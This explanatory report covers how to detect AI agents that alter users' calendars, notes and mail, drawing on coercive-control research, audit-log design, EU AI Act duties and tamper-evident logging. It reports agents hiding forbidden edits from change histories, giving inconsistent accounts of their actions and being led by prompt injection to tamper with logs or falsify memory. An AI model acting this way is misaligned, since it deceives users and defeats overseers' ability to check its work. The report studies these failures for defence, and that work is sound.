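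Even without false details, the logs were often confusing. The researchers logged in to each account five times, but the security log at the messaging service Slack showed 20 logins. One of X's logs showed three active sessions when there were two, and two others were empty. Reaching a log took more than three clicks from the main page on average, and as many as six.

When Bhattacharya and colleagues reported these problems, they received 25 substantive replies. In most of them, the company classified the report as not applicable or outside the scope of its security programme, usually because an attacker would need to have access to the account already. An abusive partner often has that access, and an agent has it by design.

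These results measure how well the logs expose a secret login, which is the wrong test for most agents. An agent that someone has connected to a calendar doesn't need to log in secretly. A list of connected apps shows only that it has access, which the user already knew. The survivor whose partner read her Facebook messages faced a similar limit, because the log could have revealed his device but not which messages he had opened. To investigate the supplier case, the user would need a list of what the assistant did once it had access.

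### Notices that nobody acts on

A log helps only people who think to look at it, so some services also send notices. Of the 71 services with some kind of log or notice, 34 sent no notices during the tests, and another 30 sent notices but not for every login.

Sending more notices might not help much. In a 2024 study by Markert and others, cited by Bhattacharya and colleagues, around 80% of people who received a notice of a suspicious login took no protective step, such as changing their password. Markert's team attributed this to people not understanding the notices. In an earlier study that Daffalla and colleagues describe, Redmiles interviewed people whose Facebook accounts had been the target of suspicious login attempts. The notices contained so little information that users assumed they were false alarms.

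Some of Markert's participants also had warning fatigue, the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many. Bhattacharya and colleagues therefore recommend that logs list every login, but they don't recommend a separate notice for each. They suggest marking unusual entries, explaining why they are unusual, and letting users dismiss false alarms.

Warning fatigue would probably be worse with agents. Suspicious logins are rare for most people, but an agent that manages a busy inbox might make a hundred changes a day. Someone notified of each one would soon stop reading the notices. A weekly summary might work better if it listed only changes to dates, amounts and deadlines, with the old value beside the new one. The calendar or mail service would have to write the summary, because the agent could leave things out.

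People often learn of a problem from someone else. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 294 people about hijacked accounts, in which only 29% had learned of the hijacking from the service. Most had heard from other people who noticed something odd. The colleague who asked about the missing delivery gave the user the same kind of warning, but the user ignored it because the records contradicted it.

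### How far the comparison with an abuser goes

Research on survivors of coercive control is useful for detecting AI agents that manipulate users, mainly because both cases involve an insider who has valid access and whose individual acts look normal. An outside helper is also useful in both cases, because someone with separate records and a separate memory can notice what the person being deceived no longer can.

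Investigators may also need to avoid alerting the agent. The Australian Institute of Family Studies warns that an abuser can learn from an appointment reminder on a shared calendar that the victim is seeking help. An agent that reads a user's mail could likewise find the user's message to a friend about its suspicious edits. Nobody has shown that a deployed agent would respond by hiding more of its edits. But Anthropic found that an early model kept forbidden edits out of a change history, so investigators would be sensible to use an account and device the agent cannot reach.

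Cutting off an abuser's access can be much more dangerous than cutting off an agent's. Burne James and colleagues point out that victims face the greatest risk when they leave, because abusers often become more violent or turn to violence for the first time. A consultant may therefore advise a client to make a safety plan before logging an abuser's phone out of an account. A person who suspects only the agent can usually save copies of the evidence and then withdraw its access the same day, without risking violence.

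Fear also helps an abuser keep control after the victim has recognised the abuse. Some survivors told Freed and colleagues that they put up with online harassment because they thought reporting it would make things worse. An agent's user has no such reason to stay silent. Environment-level manipulation depends on the user not noticing it, and might end once they notice.

Dependence on an agent partly resembles dependence on an abuser. Many survivors couldn't leave because the abuser paid for the phone or the home. A user can usually switch to another agent or do the work themselves, but this is harder for some people. A blind person who relies on an agent to read all their mail, for example, would have trouble checking the agent's work without help.

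The comparison is weakest on motive. The abuser Stark describes wants to dominate a particular person and often tries to control many parts of that person's life. The agents that have hidden things so far mostly hid or misreported their own work. If that continues, an investigator who expected the intimidation and isolation typical of coercive control would be looking for the wrong pattern. Describing an accidental software error in the language of abuse would also make it harder to see what went wrong.

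The same AI model may work for millions of people. If users allowed it, the developer could compare many people's records and might find a pattern too faint to see in any one of them. Nobody investigating a partner for coercive control has this advantage, because an abuser may have only one victim.

### When an abuser controls the agent

An AI agent that works for a victim becomes a tool of coercive control when the abuser gives it orders. None of the studies above describes such a case, but the conditions for it are common. Abusers often set up or pay for the devices a victim uses, and Alshehri and colleagues note that whoever configures a smart home device has more power over it than others in the house. The same person could just as easily set up the family's AI assistant.

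The assistant would save the abuser a lot of work. In Freed and colleagues' study, the abuser who deleted the journal had to take the phone and force its owner to give up the password. An abuser who controls an assistant could tell it once that whenever the victim makes an appointment with a lawyer, it should move the appointment by a day. The assistant would keep doing this even while the abuser was at work. The changes would appear under the assistant's name or the victim's own, and the victim would probably blame a software fault.

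Investigators could also misidentify who is responsible. Barlow and Walklate found that police sometimes misidentified which partner was the main perpetrator. When an agent is involved, police could also mistake deliberate abuse for a technical problem and refer the victim to customer support. To find the person responsible, they would need to know who can give the agent instructions and what those instructions were, including any stored in its memory or schedules.

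The reasons an agent is less dangerous than an abuser no longer apply in this situation. A person has a motive, the victim may be afraid, and the abuser will notice if the assistant stops carrying out their instructions. Turning it off immediately, which is reasonable when the agent is the only suspect, could provoke violence. A clinic would therefore have to ask who set up the assistant before advising a client to disconnect it.

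## Audit logs: recording what the agent changed

The user needs an audit log to find out that an assistant moved a delivery from 3 March to 13 March. How much the user can learn from the log depends on what each entry contains and which program writes it.

### From request to entry

In the invented supplier case, the first edit begins when the user asks the assistant to book the delivery. A program called the runtime passes this request to the language model, along with earlier messages and stored memories. The model produces a tool call, which is text that names a tool and supplies details such as the note's title and new wording. The runtime reads the call and runs the tool, since the model can't edit anything itself.

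Before an agent changes anything, something should check that it has permission. The simplest method is to tell the model to ask first. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested three models with that instruction, having them rule on 150 cases five times each. They let 78.1% of the dangerous operations go ahead. The paper's main results count a request for confirmation as going ahead, because an agent working alone might grant its own request. The models would therefore do better with a person there to answer. But repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model. A fixed rule in ordinary code would avoid this inconsistency.

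The check must also cover the content that the tool will use. In an early version of Jing's own system, the check approved only a description of the action, so an agent could swap the file afterwards. In two of seven tests, the swapped file ran and deleted a decoy. Jing then changed the system to hash the file on approval and check the hash again just before running it, and no swapped file ran in any of the seven tests. A log should likewise record the text that the tool wrote, which may differ from the text the agent proposed.

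The log must also include the old text, saved before the tool overwrites it. Published lists of what to record tend to leave it out. One list that Jing cites includes the agent's identity, the person who authorised it, the data it accessed, the operation, the outcome of the permission check and a timestamp. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by who delegated authority to whom, the operation, its target and details, the limits of the permission, the time and context, and evidence of where the information came from.

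Either list would help someone find out whether an agent exceeded its permissions. The supplier's customer has a different problem, because the assistant had permission for every edit it made.

### The supplier's three entries

A full log would contain the three entries below. Each would also name the assistant, the user it was working for and the request to book the delivery. The times are invented, like the rest of the case.

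| | Note | Calendar | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on 20 February | 10:04 | 10:05 | 10:06 |
| Permission | Standing permission to edit notes | Standing permission to edit events | Standing permission to archive mail |
| Action | Replace text | Move event | Archive message |
| Before | "Delivery 3 March" | 3 March | In the inbox, unread |
| After | "Delivery 13 March" | 13 March | In the archive, unread |
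| Last item the assistant opened | Supplier's offer of 3 March | The note | The reminder, which says 3 March |
| Result | Saved | Saved | Moved |

Anyone who reads these entries can see that the date changed in two places within a minute, and that the supplier's offer gave a different date. They can also restore the right date. Another entry, at 10:02, would show that the booking failed, and this may be the most useful entry for a user waiting for a delivery.

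The entries still leave room for an honest mistake, because the assistant opened the reminder only after it had changed both dates.

Many logs record much less. If this log recorded only that a note, an event and a message were modified, the user would learn that three things changed on 20 February, but not what they said before. Even detailed commercial logs can omit the value the user needs. Google's calendar log, for example, leaves out an event's old start time.

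A log could also keep the reasoning the model wrote before each call. That may help an investigator, but it belongs in a separate field, marked as the agent's own account. After the unwanted installation that Cuadros and Maiga investigated, the agent gave two different explanations of the same events.

### Whose edit was it?

Recording the agent's name in the log can be hard, because many agents use the user's own login. When the assistant moves the delivery, the calendar receives a valid request with the user's credential, and it will list the user as the editor unless that credential also identifies the assistant. A user who later checks the event's history would see their own name beside 13 March, which gives them one more reason to believe the date and doubt the colleague.

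Surapani and colleagues trace the problem to the number of parties involved. The person who asks for something, the agent that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a person, limit it to what that person delegated, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

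The confused deputy is an old security problem in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Prompt injection works this way: an outsider who can't access the calendar puts an instruction in an email or web page, and the agent, which does have access, carries it out. If the log lists only the account, the change appears to be the user's, and if it adds the agent's name, the change appears to be the agent's. An investigator would find the outsider only if the entry also identified the email or page that contained the instruction.

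One remedy is to give each agent its own identity. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in, argues that agents should carry a credential showing whom they are acting for and within what limits, instead of acting as though they were the user. The calendar could then record both names. NIST, the US standards agency, launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. Its cybersecurity centre argues that organisations won't get the full benefit of agents until they know how to identify and authorise them.

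Even with a separate identity, an agent that clicks through a browser in which the user is already logged in will probably still appear as the user. Naming the agent also doesn't identify who instructed it, so when two partners share an assistant, the log entry should include the name of the partner whose instruction led to the change.

### A log outside the agent's reach

An agent that can edit notes can often edit its own log, which may be just another file on the same machine. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, propose treating the language model the way an operating system treats an untrusted user. An operating system can let programs add lines to a log but not change existing ones. Most of the agents the researchers examined log to a plain file without this protection.

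They tested four open-source agents, each the most popular of its type on GitHub. OpenClaw offers the most features, IronClaw emphasises security, Nanobot has a deliberately small code base, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. The simulated attacker had no direct access to the machine and could only send the agent messages or supply material for it to use, such as an add-on. The researchers tried 16 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table shows the four attacks most relevant to altered records.

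| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper with the agent's log | Worked | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| Evade the security audit | Worked | Not applicable | Not applicable | Worked |
| Falsify the agent's memory | Worked | Not applicable | Worked | Worked |
| Replace information from another user | Worked | Worked | Failed | Worked |
| Successful attacks, out of 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

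The last of the four attacks resembles environment-level manipulation. One user gave the agent some information, the attacker asked the agent to replace it with a false version, and the agent later gave that version to the first user. The attacker chose the lie, though, and because the users were test scripts, the result doesn't show whether a person would have believed it.

Nanobot resisted log tampering even though Pirch and colleagues rate its log protection as absent. This may be because of its sandbox, an environment that limits which files an agent can reach. The sandbox is off by default in Nanobot, but the researchers turned it on.

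Most of the tests used an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers ran OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, a better model, only five of the 16 attacks worked, but those five included both attacks on the logs. The researchers did not adapt the attacks to GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might do better. Perhaps the log attacks worked because a request to clean up a log looks more harmless than a request for someone's password. An agent may also hide its changes without an attacker's encouragement, as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview did.

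Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the runtime be able to write to the log. The storage should allow new entries but no changes to old ones, or at least be tamper-evident, for example through a hash chain that links each entry to the one before. They also recommend logging incoming and outgoing messages, tool calls, permission checks, changes to the agent's memory, the installation of add-ons and any use of stored passwords or keys.

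The researchers' own experiment relied on a monitor of this kind. It ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it could record an action immediately, before the agent could undo the effects. The researchers still had to take care, because a monitor attached to one program can miss what happens in other programs started by that program.

For mail and calendars, the online service is a natural place to keep the log because it makes the change on its own servers, which an agent with an ordinary user's permissions can't alter. The service has no record of what the user asked the agent to do, though, so an investigator would want the runtime's log too. Comparing the two could also show that one is incomplete, for example if the calendar's log shows an edit by the assistant but the runtime's log has no matching tool call.

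### Entries that go missing

A log can lose entries without anyone tampering with it. Jing built a system on separation of duties, an accounting principle under which nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action. One part plans an action, another approves or refuses it, a third carries it out and a fourth reviews the log. In the main tests, which ran one action at a time, the log was complete.

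When several programs wrote to the log at once, records disappeared without an error message. Two programs lost 9.66% of the records, four lost 21.93% and eight lost 31.32%. Jing stopped the losses by making each program wait its turn, but each write then took about 4.5 times as long. The program that read the log also skipped damaged lines without reporting them, so Jing recommends a separate check that counts them.

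Losses of this size could be serious for the supplier's customer. If each log entry has the same independent chance of disappearing, all three entries survive 74% of the time with two writers and 32% of the time with eight. These figures are rough because real losses may come in clusters. An investigator who found a changed date with no log entry might wrongly conclude that the user had changed it by hand, or that the assistant had deleted the entry to hide the change.

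Jing measured one system, which stored its log in a plain file, on one Windows computer. A large service that uses a database designed for many simultaneous writers should lose far fewer entries. But with any log, a developer who checks completeness by testing one action at a time could miss the problem.

Protecting the log also depends on the sandbox around the agent. Jing's system used one to keep the agent away from the log. In one of 66 test cases, the sandbox let the agent delete a file outside its permitted folder, without warning, because the file was on another drive. It might also have let the agent delete a log on that drive.

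### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on both logging and manipulation. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. A system can be high-risk because of its role in certain regulated products (Annex I) or because of its use, such as remote biometric identification (Annex III).

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system after its release. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other systems should record, so this depends on the system's purpose and risks. A provider could therefore decide that its logs don't need to include the values the agent replaced.

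*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, the usual log of inputs, outputs, times and tool calls does not satisfy Article 12. According to the paper, many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from poor oversight, and such a log doesn't capture them.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use these systems (deployers) must keep any logs under their control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them. The article does not give the workers or the people affected by those decisions a right to read the logs.

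These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 12 and 26 until 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that is kept up to date, only one standard had appeared by October 2026, on quality management.

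The ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause harm or are likely to. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that all these conditions must hold. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to distort behaviour, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The harm must be significant, and the European Commission's *Recital 29* includes financial harm.

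A tenant who missed the deadline to end a lease because an agent had changed the date in their calendar might lose enough money to meet the threshold for harm. A delivery that arrived ten days late probably wouldn't cause enough harm. A court would also have to decide whether a false calendar entry counts as a deceptive technique when nobody designed the agent to deceive.

The tenant would have trouble proving any of this without a log, even if the ban on manipulation covers the assistant. A personal calendar assistant is probably not a high-risk system, so Article 12 wouldn't require it to keep one. Article 26 wouldn't help either, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

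American guidance focuses more on protecting logs. NIST's catalogue of security controls, which Jing cites, calls for separation of duties and for protecting audit records against unauthorised changes and deletion. An organisation could follow both recommendations without ever showing users the log entries.

### A log the user can read

OpenAI has proposed giving users a ledger of an agent's actions so they can check its work without approving every step. Neither this ledger nor the panel of files in Google's Spark would help much unless it showed the values from before each change. The supplier's customer needs a line such as "Delivery moved from 3 March to 13 March by the assistant, 20 February, 10:05". The calendar service, not the assistant, should display that line.

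A log this detailed would contain a second copy of much of the user's mail and notes. If the user deleted a letter from a doctor, its text could remain in the log. Google warns that agents' logs may contain sensitive information and need protection. Pirch and colleagues tested four agents and found that all of them could leak such information, since one user could extract a secret that another user had given the agent.

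Their log-tampering test also shows how privacy and security can conflict. The researchers put a secret into a conversation, which the agent logged, and then told the agent to remove the secret from the log. Someone who had pasted in a password by mistake might make the same request. A log could allow such deletions if the user made the request directly to the runtime or the service, and if the deletion left an entry recording who removed something and when.

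Pirch and colleagues recommend logging selectively and restricting who can read the logs, but they don't say which content to leave out. The service could store a hash in place of the old text, but then the user couldn't recover the old wording. A hash also protects short values poorly, because anyone could hash every date in a year and see which one matches.

The service might instead keep old values only for dates, amounts and names, and record only the location of an archived message. That would be enough for the supplier's three entries, but it would miss a reworded promise in a contract. Or the service could encrypt the old text so that only the user can unlock it. The agent must not have access to the key, and if the user loses the key, the old text can no longer be read.

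Deleting old entries also limits the harm if someone breaks into the log, but people may not discover a false record until after the evidence has been deleted. If an agent changed the tenant's deadline in November and the log kept entries for six months, the evidence would be gone by the end of May, before the deadline on 30 June.

Who can read the log matters as much as what it records. The person whose records the agent edits should be able to read it, but whoever set up the agent should not get the same access automatically. If an employer or an abusive partner controls the assistant, a full log lets them read the other person's mail, including messages that person has deleted.

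## Tamper-evident records: showing that a log was changed

An audit log that names the assistant and keeps the old date helps only if nobody has edited the log since. Pirch and colleagues recommended storage that lets programs add entries but not change old ones. But whoever administers that storage, such as an employer, a partner who set up the assistant, or the company that runs the calendar, can still change entries. Cryptography can't prevent this, but it can ensure that a change leaves a mismatch for others to find.

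These methods protect the log but not the calendar. When the assistant in the supplier case moves the delivery from 3 March to 13 March, every cryptographic check will pass because the log correctly records the move. The checks are useful if the assistant or anyone else later tries to rewrite or remove that entry.

### A chain of hashes

The simplest method is a hash chain, in which the logging program computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

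h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, the two bars join the two, and H is the hash function. The first entry has no previous hash, so the program uses a fixed value such as zero.

A toy hash function shows the effect and, unlike a real one, is quick to work out by hand. It multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the numbers in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. The assistant changed the note at 10:04, from the 3rd to the 13th, so the first sum is 1004 + 3 + 13 = 1020, which leaves 020. The 10:05 calendar entry gives 7 × 20 + 1005 + 3 + 13 = 1161, which leaves 161. The assistant archived the reminder, which mentions 3 March, at 10:06. That gives 7 × 161 + 1006 + 3 = 2136, which leaves 136.

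If someone edited the log to show that the calendar event had moved from 12 March, the change would look like a small correction.

| Log entry | Value recorded at the time | Value recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Note, 10:04 | 020 | 020 |
| Calendar, 10:05 | 161 | 170 |
| Reminder, 10:06 | 136 | 199 |

The note's value still matches, but the calendar's and the reminder's do not. The reminder's value differs even though nobody changed its entry, because a change anywhere in a chain alters every later value.

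The toy function is easy to defeat, because changing the dates to the 2nd and the 14th would leave the total the same. A real function such as SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result.

The chain's main weakness is that someone who controls the log can rewrite it, and a better hash function does not fix this. They can change the calendar entry, then replace 161 with 170 and 136 with 199, and the log will pass every check. They can also delete the last entry, the one about a reminder. The log then ends at 161, and nothing in it shows that a third entry existed. A person who wrote down 136 somewhere else can detect either change, because the log no longer ends with that number.

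### Destroying the key after each entry

Another way to stop someone from recomputing the chain is to make each entry depend on a secret that the computer then deletes. An intruder who takes over the computer today cannot secretly rewrite what it logged yesterday. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described this property in 1997 and called it forward integrity.

*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a method for detecting changes to a log. Before the log starts, the computer shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, the computer extends the hash chain and uses the current key to compute a short code from the latest hash. This code, called a message authentication code, is like a digital signature except that the same key makes and checks it. The computer then hashes the key to get the next one and erases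 the old key.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who arrives after the third entry finds the fourth key but can't recover the first three. If the intruder rewrites the calendar entry, its code will be wrong. The trusted machine knows the first key, so it can compute all the others and check every code. An intruder can still alter an entry in the short time between the computer writing it and erasing its key.

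The intruder can still delete entries. Schneier and Kelsey therefore end each finished log with a closing record, which an intruder can't forge at an earlier point in the log. Entries missing from the end of an open log are harder to detect, because the log has no closing record yet. To detect them, the trusted machine would need to know how many entries to expect.

No method of this kind can protect what the computer records after the break-in, because from then on the intruder decides what goes into the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that a computer with a fast and reliable connection can send each entry to the trusted machine at once. Otherwise, its owner has to decide how often to send entries, based on how often they expect a break-in. To prevent deletion, rather than just detect it, the owner needs a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disc or paper. The astronomer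 Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

The method also helps with privacy. Each entry has its own encryption key, which the computer derives from that entry's secret and its type. The trusted machine can give a helper the keys to only some types of entry, and the helper can read those entries but not alter them. A user could show someone the calendar changes without revealing a letter from a doctor.

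Forward integrity assumes that the logging program could be trusted at the start. That is reasonable if the threat is an outsider who breaks in later. But an agent that could read the program's memory from the first day would have the first key and could rewrite the whole log. So could an employer or partner who runs the program.

### Trees and short proofs

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that whoever keeps the log may cheat at any time. The keeper must therefore prove to outside auditors that each entry is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions.

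A hash chain can prove that an old entry matches the latest hash, but the proof is long because the auditor needs every entry or hash in between. In a log with a million entries, that means half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. In the supplier case, the log has a fourth entry, from 10:02, which records that the booking failed. The program hashes each of the four entries separately. It then hashes the booking's hash together with the note's, and the calendar's together with the reminder's. Hashing those two results together produces the root, which depends on all four entries.

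An inclusion proof shows that the calendar entry is in the log. The keeper provides the entry and two hashes, one for the reminder and one for the pair made up of the booking and the note. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with the reminder's hash, combines that with the pair's hash, and compares the outcome with the root. If anyone has changed the old date in the entry, the outcome will not match.

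Each time the log doubles in size, the proof grows by one hash. A million entries is about 20 doublings, so the proof needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach built a log of 80 million entries whose proofs took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a hash chain. Their proofs were longer than the minimum partly because each also included a path to a more recent entry.

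A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the assistant makes four more changes the next day. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to the root of the four new entries. The keeper provides the root of the new entries, and an auditor who saved the old root can check the new one with a single calculation. Most logs need proofs with more hashes, but a proof for a million entries never needs more than about 40.

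Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses both kinds of proof on a large scale. Browsers use these certificates to check that they have reached the right site, and the logs let a site's owner discover that somebody has obtained a certificate in the site's name.

Crosby and Wallach also found a way to prove that a list of entries leaves nothing out. The program marks certain entries, such as those that change a date, when it adds them. Each point higher in the tree is marked if anything below it is, and the hashes cover the marks too. A user could then ask for every date change in March and check that none are missing, while skipping the unmarked branches. The proof depends on the program having marked the entries correctly.

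The same technique lets the keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was deleted. For example, a service could discard the text of archived mail after six months but keep all date changes for two years. The change to the tenant's lease deadline would then still be in the log in June.

### Two versions of one log

Hashes and proofs only help a person who has a trustworthy root to compare them with. If the user gets the root from the log's keeper when checking, the keeper can rebuild the whole tree around a false entry and provide a new root that matches it, so someone other than the keeper must already have the real root.

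For a single user, a phone that the agent can't reach could be enough, if it saves the log's 32-byte root every hour. A friend could also keep a copy. The root reveals almost nothing about the log, whatever its size, so the friend would not learn what was in the user's mail.

Saving roots on one phone doesn't stop the keeper from maintaining two versions of the log. In the user's version, the 10:05 entry records that the user moved the delivery, while in the auditor's version it records that the assistant did. Each version's proofs verify against its own root, so the user and the auditor will both conclude that the log is sound. Crosby and Wallach require auditors to exchange the roots they have received, or the keeper to publish each root where everyone will see the same one, such as in a newspaper.

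If the keeper shows two audiences different versions of the log, they can detect it by comparing roots, because two versions of the same length should have the same root. If the lengths differ, the auditor can demand a consistency proof, which the keeper won't be able to produce. To avoid detection, the keeper would have to stop the two audiences from comparing roots for as long as the log exists.

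Independent witnesses can make that comparison routine. Each witness receives every new root, asks for proof that it extends the previous one, and signs it if the proof is valid. The user's software could refuse any root that lacks signatures from most of the witnesses, say two out of three. Any two majorities share at least one witness, and an honest witness won't sign two conflicting roots, so the keeper would need a dishonest witness to get two conflicting versions of the log accepted.

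Each root needs only one auditor to check it. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors could also check a random sample. If they check one root in ten, a keeper who tampers once will escape detection 90% of the time, but one who tampers with 50 separate roots will escape only about once in 200 times. Sampling will therefore probably catch a long campaign but not a single false date, which may be enough to make a tenant miss a deadline.

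Separate logs can also be used to check each other. Schneier and Kelsey describe a protocol in which two computers record each other's latest hashes. If the notes app, the calendar and the mail service in the supplier case did this every hour, someone who wanted to rewrite the calendar's log undetected would also have to change the other two logs.

### A flight recorder for agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in a log designed for AI agents. Their program intercepts each tool call and writes an entry with eight parts:

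- the action the model proposed
- the rules that the system checked, and the result
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what changed
- the material the agent had read
- the versions of the software involved
- any other agent that had delegated the task

In the supplier case, the part on what changed could hold both dates. The part on what the assistant had read would include a hash of the supplier's offer, so an investigator could tell whether the assistant had opened the offer before writing 13 March. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers forbid customers to log it.

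The program links the entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for each batch, usually of 100 entries. It hashes the tree's root together with the previous batch's final hash and posts the result on a public ledger, or blockchain, which many computers maintain together so that no single owner can rewrite it. The ledger receives only 32-byte hashes, and the entries stay with whoever runs the agent.

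The researchers made a log of 10,000 artificial entries and attacked it in four ways, at ten positions each. They edited entries, deleted them, swapped their order, and forked the log by creating a second version with the same beginning. The table shows how many attacks the recorder detected as the researchers added each layer of protection.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and ledger |
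|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed one edit and one deletion, both at the last entry, where no later hash exists to reveal the change. Every check except the ledger missed the fork, because each version was consistent with itself.

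These figures show that the program works as designed, but they are a poor guide to how often it would catch a real intruder. The 90% for the chain implies that the simulated attacker did not recompute the later hashes. An attacker who did would have gone undetected every time. Each attack also ran only once per position. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that, after a break-in, detecting that the end of the log is missing requires a copy on another machine.

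Full protection adds little time and storage. A typical entry took 47.6 millionths of a second, compared with 20.3 for a plain log. The increase is therefore about 27 millionths, though the paper's summary gives the total of 48 as the added time. Entries grew from 272 to 512 bytes. About one entry in a hundred took much longer, around 30 thousandths of a second, because the program had to close a batch and sign a transaction for the ledger. An assistant that made a hundred changes a day would fill about 19 megabytes a year, not counting long emails.

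Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether the eight-part entries make an investigation easier. They planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 matches in a plain log, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured log returned only the correct one. The researchers planned both the failures and the searches, so an investigator who doesn't know what to look for should expect a smaller benefit.

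### Is speed still a problem?

Crosby and Wallach's older system was fast enough for a personal assistant too. It could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine computed the signatures, which is more than anyone's calendar would need.

Speed matters for monitors that record everything a computer does. The one Pirch and colleagues used ran in the kernel, where a busy machine can produce far more events than an agent produces tool calls. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) presents Nitro, the first tamper-evident logging system built entirely in eBPF, a technology for running small programs safely inside the kernel. A variant, Nitro-R, lowers overhead further by reducing the log before it leaves the kernel. Anyone relying on a reduced log would need to know what the reduction removes, since it might remove an important event.

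Hash chains also slow a log down, because each entry needs the hash of the one before, so two programs cannot add entries at the same moment. Bindschaedler and colleagues send all entries through a single writer for this reason. This restriction can also help keep records intact. Jing used a similar fix to stop programs from losing each other's records, so a correctly built chain should avoid those losses too.

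### Public ledger or ordinary witness

The cost of posting a hash on a ledger depends heavily on the ledger. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public ledger, and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They measured the computing work on a test network but assumed the prices, so the real cost could differ a lot.

An assistant that makes a hundred changes a day would post one hash a day, which at those prices comes to about 84 cents a year on the cheaper network and about $2,500 on Ethereum. But someone would have up to a day to rewrite new entries before their hash became public. The researchers assumed an agent that acts once a second and so fills a batch of 100 in less than two minutes. A personal assistant should instead post at fixed intervals, such as every hour, which would cost about $20 a year on the cheaper network.

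A ledger's main advantage is that the two sides of a dispute don't have to agree beforehand on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider two companies whose agents worked together and caused harm, where neither company accepts the other's records. They concede that a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can choose a witness in advance. They compared these alternatives without testing them.

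Most users of personal agents are in that easier position. A user and a calendar service could name two or three witnesses when the account opens. If the service also signs each root, the user can keep the signed copy as proof that the service issued it. In a household where one partner controls the assistant, the other may have less freedom to choose a witness. A ledger would solve only part of that problem, because the controlling partner could still refuse to hand over the entries, and they can't be recovered from a hash on the ledger.

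A ledger also leaves some need for trust. Somebody has to establish which account on the ledger belongs to the recorder. If the operator secretly ran two recorders with two accounts, each could post hashes for its own version of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore have each recorder publish its account, for example in a signed document. If the operator delays posting, only someone who watches the ledger regularly will notice.

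### What the December 2026 announcements mean for signatures

Signed roots are good evidence only if nobody can forge the signature. In a joint statement with OpenAI in early December, Anthropic (2026) reported that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

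The public does not know whether signatures are at risk. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the flaws weaken or break the affected methods.

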